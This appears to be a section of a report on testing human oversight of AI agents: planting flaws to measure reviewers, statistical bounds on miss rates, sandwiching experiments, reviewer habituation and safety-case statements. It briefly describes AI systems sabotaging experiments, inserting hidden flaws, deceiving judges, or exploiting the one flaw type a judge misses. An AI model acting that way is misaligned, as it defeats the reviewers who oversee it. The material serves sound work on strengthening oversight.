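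Where the developer plants the flaws determines what the test measures. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and its staff read about 50. A flaw planted at random in that activity would almost never reach a person, so it would mainly test the monitors. To test the reviewers, the developer has to plant flaws among the cases they are about to read.

Past mistakes by the same agent are a good source of realistic flaws. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests another method, instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws and then counting how many attempts the company's oversight catches. Either way, the software has to stop the planted action before it does harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) includes this safeguard in its plan for testing people who approve AI agents'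 actions at banks.

The developer should also plant items known to be harmless. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted flaw, and only the harmless items would reveal the false rejections. Harmless plants also help to check whether planted items look real. If people can tell them from ordinary harmless items, something other than a flaw is giving them away, such as an odd file date or writing style.

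A reviewer who finds a planted flaw should review the work again without it, as airport screeners do, because the work may also contain a real flaw. Even then, the measured detection rate is probably too high. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting flaws also makes flaws more common, which counteracts the low-prevalence effect, so the measured rate applies only while the planting continues.

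### How many tests it takes

Suppose a judge misses a share p of harmful items, and the tests are independent. The judge's chance of catching every harmful item in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. A judge with a higher miss rate would miss at least one item in n tests more than 95% of the time.

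Showing that a judge's miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the judge misses one item, showing a rate below 1% takes about 470 tests in total, and if the judge misses two, it takes about 630.

The developer has to fix the number of tests in advance and count all of them. A judge whose true miss rate is 1% has a 5% chance of missing nothing in a run of 300 tests. If the developer starts again after every failed run and makes up to ten attempts, the chance of getting a run with no misses rises to about 40%.

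A reviewer who handles 40 items a day, one in 50 of them a planted flaw, would need 375 working days to complete 300 tests. Ten reviewers could finish in less than two months, but the bound would then apply to their average. If one reviewer is much worse than the others, that average can be relied on only if the software assigns work at random, so that an AI agent can't choose who sees it.

The tests also have to be different enough to count as independent. If a developer makes 300 flaws by varying 30 originals, and a judge who spots one version always spots the others, there are effectively only 30 tests. The upper bound is then about 10% instead of 1%.

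Showing that a judge is unreliable takes far fewer tests than showing that the judge is reliable. If a reviewer misses 40 of 100 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is roughly 31% to 50%. Given the error rates in earlier experiments, many developers will get a result like this long before they reach 300 tests.

### A rate for these questions only

The 3/n bound limits the judge's average miss rate over the items from which the developer drew the tests. Suppose a judge catches everything except one kind of flaw, which appears in 0.5% of those items. The judge has a 22% chance of passing 300 tests without a miss, and the developer would then correctly conclude that the miss rate is below 1%. But an AI system that learned to produce only that kind of flaw would get every one of them past the judge.

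For a debate, the tests should therefore come from the induced distribution. Wei Dai objects that one debate draws on a tiny fraction of all questions, so the tests should also come from debates of the kind the guarantee covers. For sabotage, there may be no real cases to sample. A developer can use attempts by an AI system that tries to get past the reviewers, but the result is weak evidence about a more capable system.

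The judge's instructions and the rules for what the judge sees also have to stay fixed during the test. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that chooses a rule for sending an AI agent's work to human review, freezes it, and then tests it on new cases. The paper applies this procedure to 750 questions about patients' medical records. Two agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's answers and only 29.6% of the second's to reach the same target of 76%. A new agent therefore needs a new test, even if it is as accurate as the old one.

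### When nobody knows the right answer

Planted flaws are useful only if the tester knows what is wrong, so they can't measure how well people judge questions that nobody can answer with confidence, such as whether an AI system's new research result is sound.

Sandwiching tests an oversight method, such as debate, on questions that experts can settle but the judges can't. The AI system is "sandwiched" between the two groups because it does better than the judges would alone but worse than the experts. The judges use the method without the experts' help, and the researchers then compare the judges' verdicts with the experts' answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 2021 proposal by Cotra and cites the chatbot experiment by Bowman and colleagues as an example.

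If non-experts helped by debate reach the experts' answer on 90% of medical questions, that is good evidence of how well non-experts judge medical questions, but weaker evidence that experts would judge well on questions beyond their own knowledge. Researchers can partly check this by repeating the experiment with harder questions and more expert judges, to see whether the error rate stays level. But any misconception the experts share will be counted as the right answer. The AI system may also have no reason to deceive the judges in the experiment, though it might have one in use.

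A judge can also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. If a judge rejects a faulty proof because of a step that was correct, the verdict counts as a success, but the judge may accept the next proof with the same fault. *FindTheFlaws* therefore provides five datasets of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Some answers are correct, and others contain errors that experts have located or described. Researchers can use them to test whether a judge can identify the error in a flawed answer as well as reject it.

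These abilities can differ considerably. On a set of science questions, the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* reports that GPT-4o was about as good as two other AI models at telling correct answers from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. On flawed medical answers, the best model named the same error as the experts 80% of the time, while a single clinician did so 34% of the time. The clinician's score may understate human ability, because the reference answers drew on several clinicians and experts can describe the same problem differently. The hardest task was explaining what was wrong with arguments that reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. The best model scored 40% and the human experts 26%.

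The datasets are better for comparing oversight methods than for certifying a judge. People or AI models introduced many of the errors on purpose, and a system trained to win debates might make different ones. The medical set contains only 160 flawed answers, so a judge who caught them all would have shown only that their miss rate is below about 1.9%. The best models already match or beat the experts on several of the datasets, which leaves fewer questions for sandwiching, because it needs experts who outperform the model.

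### Signs that a judge is getting worse

Work records can suggest that reviewers have become less careful, but they can't prove it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The reviewers may have become careless, but the agents' code may also have improved, and the study could not measure its quality. Planting flaws of constant difficulty would help to distinguish these explanations, because a reviewer who remains careful should catch as many of them as before, even if the rest of the code improves.

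A judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents on several tasks. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. Many ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, so a reviewer who does a lot of checking may still miss defects.

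Workload is a more useful sign, because it can rise before mistakes do. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from an aviation security research centre, describes a study of threat image projection records in which detection fell after ten minutes when screeners were busy. A developer should therefore compare results from the start and end of each session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases arrive, and finds that sending every case to the reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer. A growing backlog is another warning sign. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident set off 5,000 alarms and staff could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years.

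The developer needs to decide in advance when to stop relying on the verdicts. Suppose a team normally misses 2% of planted flaws, and the developer suspends approvals whenever the team misses six or more in a batch of 100. If the miss rate stayed at 2%, only about 1.6% of batches would trigger a suspension by chance. A rise to 10% would be detected in the first batch 94% of the time, but a rise to 5% only 38% of the time, because smaller increases take longer to detect.

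Some events should suspend approvals immediately, whatever the scores, for example if evidence shows that reviewers can recognise the plants, if the AI system tries to manipulate a reviewer, or if a real harmful action gets through that resembles nothing in the tests. During a suspension, the system should refuse actions that need approval, because letting them run would remove the check just when it had failed.

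### A statement for a safety case

Hsu and colleagues propose a format for claims about AI agents that also suits claims about judges. Their profile for a bank's agent states what the agent may do, in what setting, with how much autonomy and under which controls. It also sets minimum results that the agent must meet even if its average on other measures is good, gives an expiry date and lists the changes that void the claim.

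In the invented example below, a company lets an AI agent delete old customer files, and a staff member must approve each deletion.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Judge | One of 12 trained reviewers, whom the software chooses at random for each deletion |
| Task | Compare the proposed deletion with the customer's signed request, and refuse it if it includes any file that the request does not name |
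| False acceptances | 12 of 600 planted harmful deletions (2.0%, 95% upper bound 3.3%) |
| False rejections | 30 of 600 planted harmless deletions (5.0%, 95% upper bound 6.8%) |
| Question distribution | Harmful deletions: half drawn at random from the agent's past mistakes, half from attempts by a copy of the agent instructed to get past reviewers. Harmless deletions: a random sample of past requests that two experts had checked. All appeared at random times over three months |
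| Working conditions | At most 40 deletions per reviewer per day, with a planted harmful one in about every 50 |
| Not covered | Forged requests, and agents more capable or persuasive than the one in the tests |
| Expiry | Three months after the last test |
| Void if | The developer changes the agent, trains it on the reviewers' verdicts, changes the approval screen or stops the planting; the workload exceeds the limit; the reviewers miss six or more harmful plants in a batch of 100; or anyone finds that reviewers can recognise the plants |

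The rest of the safety case should use the upper bound of 3.3%, not the measured 2.0%. At that rate, an agent that attempted five harmful deletions would get at least one approved about 15% of the time, if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. The company therefore also needs backups that the agent cannot delete.

A similar statement could support the premise about good human input in the debate safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. In that statement, the developer would also have to list as untested the assumption that judges do no worse on questions nobody can settle, even though sandwiching experiments could make it more or less plausible.
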